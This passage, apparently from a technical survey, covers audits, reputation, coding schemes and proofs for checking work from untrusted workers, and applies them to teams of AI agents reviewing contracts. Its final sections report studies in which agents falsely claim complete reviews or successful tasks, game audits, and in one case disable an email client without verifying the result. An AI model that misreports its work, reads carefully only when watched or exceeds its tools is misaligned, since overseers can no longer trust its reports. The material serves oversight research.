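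Honest mistakes raise the required audit rate further, because an audit can't distinguish a breach that an agent missed from one it never looked for. If *e* is the chance that an audit penalizes an agent that did the reading, *d* − *e* replaces *d* in the formula. The required rate would rise to only about 28% of batches for an agent that missed 7.1% of breaches, as GPT-4.1 did in the tests by Liu and colleagues, and to about 40% for one that missed 30.6%, as the small Qwen3 model did. For the clause types that models almost never find, *d* and *e* are nearly equal, so no realistic audit rate would give the agent an incentive to read.

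The coordinator can avoid much of this by planting contracts with known breaches. If it plants one in 10% of batches and keeps the £400 penalty, it has a 10% chance per batch of catching an agent that reports "none" for everything, without rereading anything. If it plants one in half of all batches, it doesn't need a penalty either. This works only if the agent can't recognize the planted contracts. Some of the planted breaches also have to be subtle, because a firm could replace reading with a keyword search that finds the obvious ones.

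Reynouard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for blockchains. In protocols where a decision becomes final once enough members approve it, each member should check a proposal before approving it, but checking costs money, so members are tempted to leave it to others. They prove that in the standard protocols, honest checking is almost never an equilibrium, while skipping the check is a very stable one. Fines for visible violations make honest checking an equilibrium that survives small changes in the numbers of Byzantine and rational members. If the protocol also injects deliberate errors, honest checking remains an equilibrium for any numbers of these members up to set limits, and skipping the check is never an equilibrium.

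The coordinator can also make the answer harder to guess. For example, it can ask for the full text of the liability clause in every contract, which an agent can't quote without opening the file. The agent could still find that clause and ignore the schedule that overrides it.

### Paying only the majority

Fernández Anta and colleagues show that when several agents read the same contract, a coordinator that pays only those who give the majority answer needs more audits.

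Suppose all the other agents have skipped the task and returned the same wrong answer. An agent that does the work will be in the minority, so it earns the fee only if there is an audit, and its expected payoff is *qR* − *c*. If it cheats like the others, it expects (1 − *q*)*R* − *qP*. Honest work is the better choice only if

$$q \ >\ \frac{R+c}{2R+P}$$

With the same fee and cost as before, that audit rate is 25% with an £8 penalty and 75% without one. Below those rates there are two equilibria, one where everybody works and one where everybody cheats in the same way, as when all five agents in the earlier example answer "no breach".

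If the coordinator instead pays everyone when it doesn't audit, no agent's pay depends on what the others report, and the required rates go back to 10% and 50%. Total fees are the same under both rules when everyone is honest, so Fernández Anta and colleagues conclude that a coordinator with paid workers would never choose to pay only the majority.

Surprisingly, the coordinator in this model needs fewer audits when workers collude, because honest work costs each of them less. Members of a colluding group all cheat or all work honestly, and when they are honest, one does the task and the others copy the answer. They share the cost of the work, but each collects its own fee and pays its own penalty. The table gives the minimum audit rates for *c* = 1 and *R* = 2.

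| Who earns the fee without an audit | How workers act | Penalty of 8 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Alone | 10% | 50% |
| Everyone | In groups of five | 2% | 10% |
| The majority | Alone | 25% | 75% |
| The majority | In groups of five | 18% | 55% |

The coordinator doesn't know who is colluding, so it has to use the rates for workers that act alone. A company that pays for five readings of a contract wants five chances to notice an error, but it gets only one if the group copies one agent's answer. Fernández Anta and colleagues regard this sharing as harmless because it only saves computation, which is true if workers never make honest mistakes.

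The same assumption explains another of their results, that the cheapest way to guarantee right answers is to hire one worker and audit it at random. In their model, audits make every worker honest and an honest worker is always right, so a second worker only adds cost. This is a good argument against using extra agents to catch cheats, but not against using them to catch mistakes.

The coordinator could also pay only when it audits. Workers then need a better than even chance of an audit to cover their £1 cost from a £2 fee, so the coordinator has to audit slightly more than half of all reports. If an audit costs £1, this comes to about £1.50 per contract, compared with £2.10 when the coordinator always pays and audits 10%. Once an audit costs more than £2.50, always paying is cheaper. But a coordinator that pays only when it audits saves money by auditing less than it promised, so the firms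 need some way to check on it.

Volunteers are easier to keep honest. Fernández Anta and colleagues assume that doing a task is no burden to volunteers and that they value the credit for it. Under these assumptions, an arbitrarily small chance of an audit is enough.

### Reputation over many jobs

A coordinator that uses the same agents repeatedly can learn which ones to trust. *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2018) studies a group of workers that all receive the same task in each round. Some always answer correctly, some always answer wrongly, and rational ones adjust their probability of cheating based on what cheating has earned them. If the coordinator doesn't audit a round, it accepts the answer whose supporters have the highest total reputation. After an audit, it updates the reputations, then audits more often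 if the cheaters held a large share of the total reputation and less often if they didn't.

The paper compares four ways to calculate reputation. One is the share of audits that a worker has passed, with a small adjustment for new workers. Two others imitate BOINC, the platform behind many volunteer computing projects, and the current BOINC rule gives no credit until a worker has passed ten audits in a row. The paper's own rule is exponential:

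$$\text{reputation} = \varepsilon^{\,\text{number of failed audits}}$$

With ε = 0.5, each failure halves a worker's reputation, and nothing restores it. Suppose eight agents always give the same wrong answer and one is always right. After three audits, the eight have a reputation of 1/8 each, which together equals the honest agent's reputation of 1. After a fourth audit, the honest agent outweighs the other eight combined.

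Christoforou and colleagues prove that with this rule the coordinator eventually receives correct answers in every round while auditing at a fixed minimum rate. The proof requires at least one honest or rational worker, and pay that covers every rational worker's costs and minimum expected benefit. Audits must also never stop completely. Without them, reputations stop changing, and the members of a group with most of the reputation can all end up cheating and still be paid indefinitely.

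In simulations with nine workers and a minimum audit rate of 1%, rational workers that began by cheating half the time became reliable in about 100 rounds, and slightly faster without reputation. When most workers were malicious, the coordinator had to audit every round without reputation, but with it the audit rate fell to the minimum even when eight of the nine were malicious.

Reputation rules adapt slowly when workers can't regain lost reputation. When five of nine reliable workers turned malicious at round 500, the system took a few hundred rounds to recover. Recovery took longer under the exponential rule than under the rule based on the share of audits passed, because the remaining good workers couldn't regain the reputation they had lost early on.

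Agents also drop out or fail to reply. Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2016), in *Internet Computing*, cite a finding that only about 5% of BOINC's workers were available more than 80% of the time. Their coordinator chooses workers from a larger pool by multiplying two scores, one for passing audits and one for replying on time. The reply score steers work away from agents that rarely answer, but it also favours an agent that replies quickly because it hasn't read anything.

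These malicious workers are easy to identify because they are wrong every time. Under the BOINC rule, passing ten audits in a row is enough to earn credit. An agent that reports "none" for every contract has a 90% chance of doing that when each audit covers a single contract, and a 60% chance of passing 50 in a row. An agent could also work honestly until the coordinator trusts it and then cheat on a valuable contract. The 2018 paper leaves such strategies to future work. Both papers also keep the set of workers fixed, but a firm whose agent has a bad record could re-enter it under a new name.

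### Workers that punish each other

Rational workers might also police one another. In *Multi-round Master-Worker Computing* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and colleagues, 2015), the coordinator announces after each round how many different answers it received. If there was more than one, some worker has deviated, and every worker cheats from then on. This would hurt them all in the long run, so no rational worker deviates.

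The penalty in this scheme grows with the number of cheats, so if five workers cheat, each of them pays 5*P*. For *n* workers, the audit rate has to satisfy

$$\frac{c}{R + P\lceil n/2\rceil} \ <\ q \ <\ \frac{R+c}{2R+nP}$$

where ⌈*n*/2⌉ is half of *n*, rounded up. With nine workers, *c* = 1, *R* = 2 and *P* = 8, the range is 2.4% to 3.9%. This looks much better than the 25% needed when unaudited pay goes to the majority, but most of the difference comes from the larger penalties. Above 3.9%, a worker would do better to be honest even if everyone else cheated, so no threat would be necessary. The threat itself reduces the audit rate only from 3.9% to 2.4%.

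That saving carries a large risk for AI agents because the scheme assumes that honest workers always agree. If nine agents each have an independent 5% chance of making an honest mistake, there is a 37% chance that their answers to the first task will differ. All nine would then start cheating, and the coordinator would usually accept what they sent. Punishing for a limited number of rounds, which is enough to deter a rational worker according to the paper, would reduce the damage but not the number of false alarms.

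### What counts as a payoff for an AI agent

The formulas need values for *c*, *R* and *P*, which are clearest when an outside firm owns the agent and earns the fee. Then *c* is what the firm saves by having the agent read less carefully, and the agent doesn't have to understand audits. If the audits make careful reading more profitable, the firm has a reason to supply an agent that reads carefully.

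The threat of losing future contracts can replace a cash penalty. If a firm makes £1 on each contract and would lose its next eight if an audit caught it cheating, the threat deters it as much as an £8 penalty would, as long as it values later income as much as income today. The threat doesn't deter a firm that is about to leave the market, because that firm has no future contracts to lose.

A fine can also encourage the behavior it penalizes. Azouvi and Hicks (2019), in *SoK*, a survey of game theory in computer security, describe a nursery that fined parents for collecting their children late. The parents treated the fine as the price of extra childcare and came even later, and they didn't go back to their earlier habits when the nursery dropped the fine. A firm might similarly treat a small penalty as the price of skipping a contract.

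Values are harder to assign when the payoff is approval. An agent whose output goes to a grader may behave as if acceptance were its reward, and rejection is often the worst that can happen to it. This resembles the case with no penalty, in which the coordinator has to audit at least half of all reports if skipping the reading is worth half as much to the agent as acceptance. But nobody knows that ratio, and a model may gain nothing by skipping the reading unless its training or instructions favoured short work.

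During training, a reward can change a model's behaviour directly. The rational workers in Christoforou and colleagues' 2018 simulations learn in a loosely similar way. With a fee of 1, a task cost of 0.1 and no penalty, a worker that does the task and earns the fee becomes 8 percentage points less likely to cheat next time. One that cheats and gets away with it becomes 9 points more likely to cheat, and one caught by an audit becomes only 1 point less likely. With a penalty of 1, a caught worker becomes 11 points less likely to cheat. In this model, audits without penalties do very little on their own to discourage cheating, and workers become honest mostly because they are paid for honest work.

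A deployed model's weights usually stay the same from one job to the next, so a penalty for one job affects later jobs only if someone puts it in the model's instructions or uses it in later training. The prospect of future work can't motivate an agent that keeps no memory between jobs and doesn't plan across them, although it can still motivate the agent's owner. Even training with audits may teach a model something other than honesty, such as reading carefully only when a document looks like one the developer would check.

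The theory therefore applies best to agents of different owners who are paid and can lose money. It is unproven for a model with unknown goals, and such a model counts as Byzantine however intelligently it behaves. If all 20 agents are copies of that model, all 20 count as Byzantine (*t* = 20), and the coordinator needs checks that work whatever the agents' goals are (see "Checking results when honest workers may be a minority").

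The "covert" adversaries that Azouvi and Hicks describe are an intermediate case that may be easier to handle. They deviate only if they can avoid detection, so the coordinator needs a high enough chance of detecting them but doesn't have to know what they gain by cheating.

The workers in all of these papers are mathematical models or simulated learners, so the papers don't show how a language model responds to an audit. A direct test would give agents batches of contracts, tell them the fee, the penalty and the audit rate, and record which files they open. If the number of skipped files fell sharply once the audit rate passed the calculated threshold, the agents would be responding roughly as the theory predicts. If they skipped equally often at audit rates of 0% and 50%, penalties would have to work through the agents' owners or training.

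## Checking results when honest workers may be a minority

Fines and audits can deter a firm that wants to make money, but they may have no effect on an agent with unknown goals. The coordinator then has to check whether the results themselves are correct. The simplest check is to compare several workers' results, which works only if enough of the workers are honest.

### How many honest workers a code needs

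Suppose *T* workers are dishonest and *H* are honest. With repetition, every worker does the whole job and the coordinator takes the majority answer. The dishonest workers may all send the same wrong answer, so *H* must be at least *T* + 1, even if the honest workers never make mistakes.

The codes that protect a job against stragglers can also correct wrong answers. In the earlier matrix example, worker *i* returns *A*₁*x* + *iA*₂*x*. Suppose the two products are the numbers 3 and 5, so workers 1 to 4 should return 8, 13, 18 and 23. Plotted against *i*, these values lie on a straight line whose intercept and slope are the two products. If worker 3 sends 20 instead of 18, the other three points still lie on a line and no other line passes through three points, so the coordinator can ignore worker 3.

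Now suppose workers 3 and 4 are dishonest and send 20 and 26. The line 2 + 6*i* passes through their two points and worker 1's honest 8. The right line passes through only two points, so the coordinator chooses the wrong line.

With *K* parts, the right results lie on a curve of degree *K* − 1, and two different curves of this kind meet at no more than *K* − 1 points. A wrong curve can therefore pass through all *T* dishonest points but at most *K* − 1 honest ones. The right curve passes through all *H* honest points, so it is sure to pass through more points than any wrong curve if *H* is at least *T* + *K*. This is the condition for a Reed-Solomon code.

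Lagrange coding extends the method to polynomials, such as squaring. To get the squares of 3 and 5, the coordinator draws the line 3 + 2*z*, which equals 3 at *z* = 0 and 5 at *z* = 1. The coordinator gives each worker a different number from this line to square. The correct results lie on the curve (3 + 2*z*)², whose values at 0 and 1 are the squares, 9 and 25. Two of these curves can meet in two points, so a wrong curve could fit two honest results and one dishonest result. With one dishonest worker, the coordinator therefore needs four honest ones. For a polynomial of degree *d*, the curve has degree (*K* − 1)*d*, and *H* must be more than *T* + (*K* − 1)*d*.

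*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026), a tutorial on outsourcing computation to untrusted workers, gives all three conditions. The table applies them to a case with three dishonest workers, *K* = 4 and *d* = 2.

| Method | Honest workers needed | In this case | Total workers | Total work, in whole jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | *T* + 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Reed-Solomon | *T* + *K* | 7 | 10 | 2.5 |
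| Lagrange | more than *T* + (*K* − 1)*d* | 10 | 13 | 3.25 |

Coding takes much less computing than repetition, but it tolerates a smaller share of dishonest workers. (The tutorial's introduction also gives a formula that contradicts the condition above, since it implies that splitting a job into more parts reduces the number of honest workers needed.) For written findings, as with stragglers, only repetition is available.

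Detecting an error takes fewer honest workers than correcting it. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *Game of Coding*, point out that *K* honest workers are enough to detect an error with a Reed-Solomon code. If all workers repeat the same computation, one honest worker is enough, because its answer will differ from any wrong one. A coordinator that accepts only unanimous answers is then safe, but it loses liveness because one dishonest worker can block every result.

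An honest majority is especially hard to guarantee when anyone can join. A firm could register one agent under 12 names, and these 12 Sybils would be a majority in a team of 20.

### Proofs of correct computation

A worker can also prove that it did a computation correctly, which makes comparison unnecessary. The coordinator sends a program *f* and an input *x*. The worker returns *y* = *f*(*x*) with a proof, a sequence of numbers derived from the computation. Checking the result and the proof takes the coordinator far less work than computing *f*(*x*) again. A worker with a wrong result has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes, so the check works even if every worker is dishonest.

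The worker does most of the computing that a proof requires. The most efficient methods rewrite the computation as a circuit of additions and multiplications in a finite field, a number system in which values wrap around at a fixed limit, and the proof has to cover the whole circuit. According to the tutorial by Akbari Nodehi and colleagues, making a proof can take more computing than the job itself, and a single server can typically handle only about 100 million gates, or operations. A language model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications per token, which is far beyond that limit.

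Rounding and many other neural network operations also translate badly into such circuits. The account by Akbari Nodehi and colleagues may be too pessimistic, since specialized proof systems reduce the computation required and the group is promoting a rival method.

Even a proof that took little compute to produce could show only that a particular model had processed contract 310 and answered "no breach", not that the answer was right. Such a proof would stop a firm from skipping contracts or using a cheaper model. The coordinator would also have to fix the model's random choices in advance, or the firm could rerun the model until it got the answer it wanted.

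### Settling a dispute by recomputing one step

In optimistic verification, the coordinator provisionally accepts a result without a full proof, and anyone who has redone the work can challenge it. The coordinator can't tell at first whether the worker or the challenger is wrong, and redoing the whole job would defeat the purpose of outsourcing it, so the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step.

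Suppose a job starts with the number 2 and has four steps: add 3, multiply by 4, subtract 5, and double. The right values after each step are 5, 20, 15 and 30, but a dishonest worker has 5, 20, 16 and 32.

1. The worker publishes its result, 32, with a hash of all four values. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. It is practically impossible to find other data with the same hash, so the worker can't change its values later.
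2. A challenger that got 30 publishes a hash of its own values.
3. Both sides reveal separate hashes for the first and second halves of the job. The hashes for the first half match, so the two sides agree up to 20.
4. They reveal the values in the second half, which first differ at the third step, 16 against 15.
5. The coordinator computes 20 − 5 itself and finds that the worker is wrong.

Each round halves the disputed part, so a job with a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The coordinator still recomputes only one step, because both sides agree on its input.

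One honest challenger is enough to catch a wrong result, however many workers are dishonest, but it needs time to object. Messages can be slow and dishonest participants may try to block them, so these systems often leave results open to challenge for several days. Challengers may also stop checking if they earn money only by exposing cheats and nobody cheats, just as a coordinator may be tempted to stop auditing. Deliberate errors, like those in the blockchain protocols that Reynouard and colleagues studied, would give challengers something to find and so a reason to keep checking.

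Every step must also give exactly the same answer each time it runs. If two honest computers round a number differently, their hashes won't match, and the coordinator will blame one of them for cheating. Agents' answers vary far more, even in wording: "Capped at £1 million" and "a £1m cap" mean the same thing but have unrelated hashes. If the disputed step is deciding whether a clause breaks the rule, asking another agent to redo it only adds another opinion. A challenge can still save work if a person makes the final decision, because that person reads one disputed clause instead of 1,000 contracts.

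### The game of coding

Repetition can allow for rounding errors but needs an honest majority, while proofs and challenges don't need one but handle approximate results badly. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali designed the "game of coding" to avoid both problems. They assume the adversary, who controls all the dishonest workers, gains only if the coordinator accepts the reports.

A 2024 paper gives the example of a blockchain program that asks outside agents for a market price. If the reports conflict and the program can't rely on a majority, it has to reject them all. The adversary then loses its reward and any chance to profit by trading on a distorted price.

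Suppose the company wants to know its total liability under the contracts. An honest agent's estimate is always within £1 million of the true total. One of two agents is honest, but the coordinator doesn't know which.

1. The coordinator announces a threshold η and commits to it.
2. The adversary sees the threshold and decides how far to distort its report. It knows the true total but not the honest agent's error.
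3. The coordinator accepts the reports if they differ by at most η times the honest error limit, which here is £η million.
4. If it accepts, it uses the midpoint of the two reports as its estimate. Otherwise, it has no result.

Two honest reports can differ by at most £2 million, so that seems the natural threshold for accepting a pair. Suppose the true total is £100 million and the honest agent reports £100.4 million. If the adversary reports £102 million, the coordinator accepts both reports and estimates the total as their average, £101.2 million. If the adversary reports £103 million, the reports differ by more than £2 million and the coordinator rejects both.

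Both sides want the coordinator to accept, but the adversary wants a large error and the coordinator wants a small one. The coordinator works out the adversary's best response to each threshold, then chooses the threshold that gives the coordinator the best outcome. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds.

### Why a looser threshold can be better

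In the tutorial's first example, the honest agent's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. PA is the probability of acceptance and MSE is the mean squared error of the accepted estimates. The two sides try to maximize

$$U_{\text{coordinator}} = -\text{MSE} + 25\,\text{PA} \qquad U_{\text{adversary}} = \log \text{MSE} + \tfrac{3}{4}\log \text{PA}$$

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues calculate that the coordinator's best threshold is 6.75.

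| | Threshold 2 | Threshold 6.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of acceptance | 0.37 | 0.807 |
| Mean squared error | 2.10 | 10.07 |
| Square root of that error | £1.4 million | £3.2 million |
| Coordinator's utility | −2.10 + 9.25 = 7.15 | −10.07 + 20.18 ≈ 10.1 |

At the strict threshold, the adversary can distort its report by 1 and be sure of acceptance, but this produces a mean squared error of only 0.33. It therefore takes a 63% risk of rejection for a distortion of about 2.26, which raises the error more than sixfold, to 2.10. At the looser threshold, a distortion of 5.75 is sure to be accepted and already produces an error of 8.35. Increasing the distortion to about 6.14 raises the error only to 10.07, so the adversary takes just a 19% risk.

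The coordinator prefers the looser threshold only because it gives accepting a result a weight as high as 25. If the weight were below about 18, the strict threshold would beat 6.75, though some other threshold might be better than both. In another of the tutorial's examples, the adversary doesn't mind rejection much and the coordinator gives acceptance a weight of only 1. The best threshold is then 2, and the coordinator never accepts anything.

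### Why Sybils don't increase the error

With more than two workers, the coordinator compares the highest report with the lowest. If the gap between them is within a permitted limit, it uses their midpoint. Suppose the limit is 6, the honest report is 100 and every dishonest worker reports 106. The coordinator then uses 103.

| Estimate | One dishonest worker | Nine dishonest workers |
|---|---|---|
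| Mean of all reports | 103 | 105.4 |
| Median | 103 | 106 |
| Midpoint of highest and lowest | 103 | 103 |

The honest report lies between the lowest and highest reports, so the midpoint is at most half the permitted gap away from it. To reach that limit, the adversary needs the honest report at one end and its own at the other, which takes only one dishonest worker. Sybils at both ends, say at 97 and 103, would move the midpoint back to 100. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2024), in a follow-up paper also titled *Game of Coding*, prove that when one worker is honest, adding dishonest workers never raises the adversary's utility or lowers the utility the coordinator can secure.

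This limit on the error holds whatever the adversary wants. With a threshold of 6.75 and honest errors of up to £1 million, an accepted estimate is always within about £4.4 million of the true total. Only liveness depends on the adversary wanting the estimate to be accepted.

But the adversary's utility in this model doesn't depend on how many fees it collects. If the coordinator pays every worker whose report it accepts, a firm with 12 Sybils earns 12 fees for one piece of work.

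Extra honest workers don't always help the coordinator. If the coordinator doesn't know how many there are, it sets the acceptance threshold as if there were only one, while the adversary adapts to the true number. The tutorial reports one example in which the coordinator's utility rose with more honest workers and another in which it fell. Utility can fall because every honest report has to be close enough to the adversary's, so the same distortion leads to rejection more often when there are more honest workers.

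### Unknown adversaries, vectors and tailored errors

To choose the threshold of 6.75, the coordinator has to know what the adversary wants. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (Akbarinodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) removes this requirement. The coordinator tries several thresholds and counts how often it accepts at each one. It can't observe the error, because it doesn't know the true value, but it can calculate the error from the threshold and acceptance rate, because a rational adversary causes the largest error those two values allow. In the first example, an acceptance rate of 80.7% at a threshold of 6.75 implies a mean squared error of 10.07, whatever the adversary's utility function.

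Finding a good threshold by trial takes many rounds. Suppose the thresholds range from 2 to 8, and the coordinator's utility changes by at most one point per unit of threshold or of acceptance probability. To get within 0.1 of the best utility with 95% confidence, the basic method tests 122 thresholds about 6,800 times each, or roughly 830,000 rounds. A faster version drops poor thresholds early. Both versions assume that the adversary considers only the current round. An adversary that plans ahead could behave differently during the trials to steer the coordinator towards a bad threshold.

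The coordinator also has to use the results of those trials. *Learning from Acceptance* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) counts the utility lost in every round and gives a method whose average loss tends to zero. The average may fall slowly, because the paper's bound allows the total loss to grow as the two-thirds power of the number of rounds (ignoring logarithmic factors). At that rate, reducing the average loss tenfold takes a thousand times as many rounds.

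Other extensions cover more kinds of results and errors. In *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2026), two workers report lists of numbers, such as the updates used to train a model. The coordinator measures the straight-line distance between the lists and, if it accepts them, averages them.

Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise*, let the adversary tailor its error to the true value, but this gives it no advantage. Suppose it adds 3 when the true total is high and subtracts 6 when it is low, and each happens half the time. Choosing between the two errors at random would give the same acceptance rate and mean squared error, because changing the true total shifts all the reports and their midpoint equally. They also describe VISTA, a 2026 system for many rounds of model training,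 which adjusts both the threshold and the size of each training step.

The proof requires that the adversary can't see the honest worker's error. In a team with a shared findings file, a dishonest agent might read the honest report first. It could then place its own report exactly at the edge of the permitted gap, and the coordinator would always accept it. In the tutorial's first example, a threshold of 6.75 would then give a mean squared error of about 15.1 and a coordinator utility of 9.9. A threshold of 2 would be much better, with an error of about 2.3 and a utility of 22.7.

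### When the game fails

The game needs at least one honest worker, meaning one whose number is within a known distance of the truth. If the adversary controls every worker, they can all report the same wrong number and the coordinator will accept it. Even without an adversary, the coordinator will accept a wrong total from 20 copies of one model that all overlook the same amendment.

For language models, nobody knows how large an honest mistake can be. An agent that overlooks one uncapped contract could be wrong by any amount. Under the acceptance rule, a single extreme report also makes the coordinator reject all the reports. If each of 20 agents independently has a 5% chance of making such a mistake, the coordinator rejects 64% of jobs even without an adversary. A few extreme reports would have little effect on a median, but Sybils could control it.

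In the game of coding, one adversary that prefers disruption can block every result by reporting an absurd number each time. This might be a competitor that wants the review to fail, or an agent following a hidden instruction. A coordinator facing repeated rejections would have to audit the reports to find out who is responsible. With proofs, however, one honest worker can get a right result accepted whatever the others do. In their comparison of methods, Akbari Nodehi and colleagues describe proofs, optimistic verification and the game of coding as all resilient to a dishonest majority, which makes the game look stronger than it is.

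The support for the game consists of proofs and numerical examples. These papers do not test it on language model agents.

### A distance between written findings

To play this game with written findings, the coordinator needs a way to measure how far apart two findings are, a limit on how far apart honest findings can be, and something to use as a midpoint.

One option is to convert each finding into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning, and use the vector version of the game. But contradictory findings such as "liability is capped" and "liability is not capped" share most of their words and may have similar embeddings. The midpoint between two embeddings also isn't a readable finding.

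A more promising option is to have each agent mark every clause as 1 (breach) or 0 (no breach). The distance between two agents is the number of clauses they mark differently. The midpoint for a disputed clause is ½, so the coordinator can treat that clause as unresolved and pass it to a person.

With more than two agents, the way the coordinator counts disagreements matters. Suppose it accepts the lists if no two differ on more than four clauses. A single dishonest agent could then add at most four false breaches. But twelve Sybils could each copy the honest agent's list and add two false breaches that no other Sybil reports. Each Sybil's list would differ from the honest list on two clauses and from every other Sybil's list on four, so the coordinator would accept them all and pass 24 false breaches to the reviewer.

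Under Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali's general rule, the coordinator prevents this by measuring the spread across all reports at once. For the contracts, it would count the clauses on which any two agents disagree and reject the lists if there were more than four.

If a person reviews every disputed clause, the adversary can't hide a breach that an honest agent has found. Without a reviewer, the adversary would use its four disagreements on the most expensive breaches. The coordinator would then need to weight clauses by the money at stake, but an uncapped liability has no maximum to use as a weight.

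The company could estimate how much honest agents differ by giving agents it runs itself the same sample of contracts. If they usually disagree on 30 clauses, a limit of four would reject nearly every job, while a limit of 30 would let an adversary send the reviewer dozens of false breaches.

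## Failures that ordinary machines do not produce

Most of the remedies so far come from research on computers, or on people who lend or rent them out, but teams of language models also fail in ways of their own. Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted these failures into a taxonomy that several later papers use. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they drew their categories from more than 200 logs of seven multi-agent frameworks. They found 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Problems with the specification, such as an agent ignoring its instructions, made up 42% of the failures, misalignment between agents 37%, and missing or faulty checks on results 21%. These percentages don't measure how often a team fails.

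*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the full dataset contains over 1,600 annotated logs. It also quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models won't remove all of these failures, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organization. Tests on 2026 models now offer a partial check of that prediction.

The taxonomy covers only some kinds of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in those logs shared a workspace and an orchestrator. When agents have different owners and keep private records, some of the 14 failures can't happen, such as losing a shared conversation history. Whether others count as failures can depend on the owner, because the same act can be loyal to one owner and a failure for another. Separating agents in this way also makes some new failures possible.

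### Unfinished work reported as complete

A MapReduce worker reports a task as complete when its program reaches the end. A bug can make the result wrong, but the program doesn't normally skip half the input and then report that it read everything. An agent writes its report as it writes any other text, and nothing forces the report to match what the agent did. This breaks the assumption that only a small group of workers fails to follow the protocol.

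*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a job much like the contracts review. Each agent had to review a set of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service, and state how it had scoped its review. The files always fitted in the model's context window. The experimenters counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file had appeared in the agent's context, whether the agent or a subagent opened it.

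Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table shows what they then reported.

| Model | Runs that missed a file | Of these, claimed a full review | Left the gap out | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
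| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

(Gemini refused three of the five tasks, so its row covers only 40 runs.)

Agents read every file in 366 runs and hid a gap in their reading in another 622. A coordinator that accepts every report without an admitted gap would therefore accept mostly incomplete reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

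These agents had instructions to explain their scope, so a coordinator could reasonably expect them to mention any files they skipped, even if a targeted search was a sensible way to do the review. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each report was misleading, using a list of the files that had appeared in the agent's context. This leaves less room for error than an open-ended judgement would.

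In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation to subagents. Agents that had to delegate covered more of the files, but that was the only benefit. When they still missed some files, a large majority of their reports were misleading. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's own statement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, so a false report from one agent can become the team's report.

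Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' reports on building or improving other agents with the record of what they had done. All nine unsupported reports claimed success, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such reports, the true rate of false admissions could be as high as 13%. A coordinator can probably concentrate its checks on reports of success.

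Asking agents to check before they report may not be enough to prevent false reports. In one set of trials in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), agents had to bring a computer system into a required state by a deadline. They failed 23 times out of 56 and reported success in 21 of those failures. In 20 of the 21, the agent had looked at the system before reporting, and sometimes what it saw contradicted its report.

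Even an independent check can come too early. In a second set of trials, agents had to delete data and failed 16 times. A separate program that read the system's state when the agent reported would have passed nine of those failures, because the state was correct at that moment but didn't last until the deadline.

A check can also test the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the main repository, but the request it was supposed to update tracked a different copy. In that study, 69% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved.

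*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which 20 researchers used six agents and tried to make them fail. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had their own email accounts, permanent storage and command-line access. Several times, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted them, for instance after being asked to delete confidential information, which remained accessible. One agent that had no tool for deleting emails disabled its whole email client to protect a secret, without properly verifying that the secret was gone.

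The researchers selected the paper's 11 cases, so the cases show that these failures happen outside benchmarks, but not how often. The agents also acted on their own less than the setup allowed. People started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run.

A coordinator that demands more progress reports from its agents can lose liveness. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested a system that required agents to mark their progress and stopped any run with a missing marker. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs, usually before the work was finished, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. The paper recommends treating an agent's progress report as a clue and getting the actual state from trusted software wherever possible.

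Some workers in volunteer computing already sent in results without doing the task, and the audits that Fernández Anta and colleagues studied address that problem. But the agents in these tests weren't paid, often did much of the work, and had evidence against their own reports in their context. Smyth and colleagues point to research suggesting that training can reward the appearance of success over honesty, but their benchmark doesn't test that explanation. If it is right, the same tendency could affect every copy of a model, so the coordinator couldn't assume that false reports are few or independent.

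### Partial results that mislead the next agent

An agent that receives a partial result as text may treat a statement in it as established fact or as an instruction. One worker's error can then cause another's, which breaks the assumption that faults are independent. In a MapReduce job, a partial result from one machine can't change how another does its work, because the reduce function merges whatever it receives according to fixed code.

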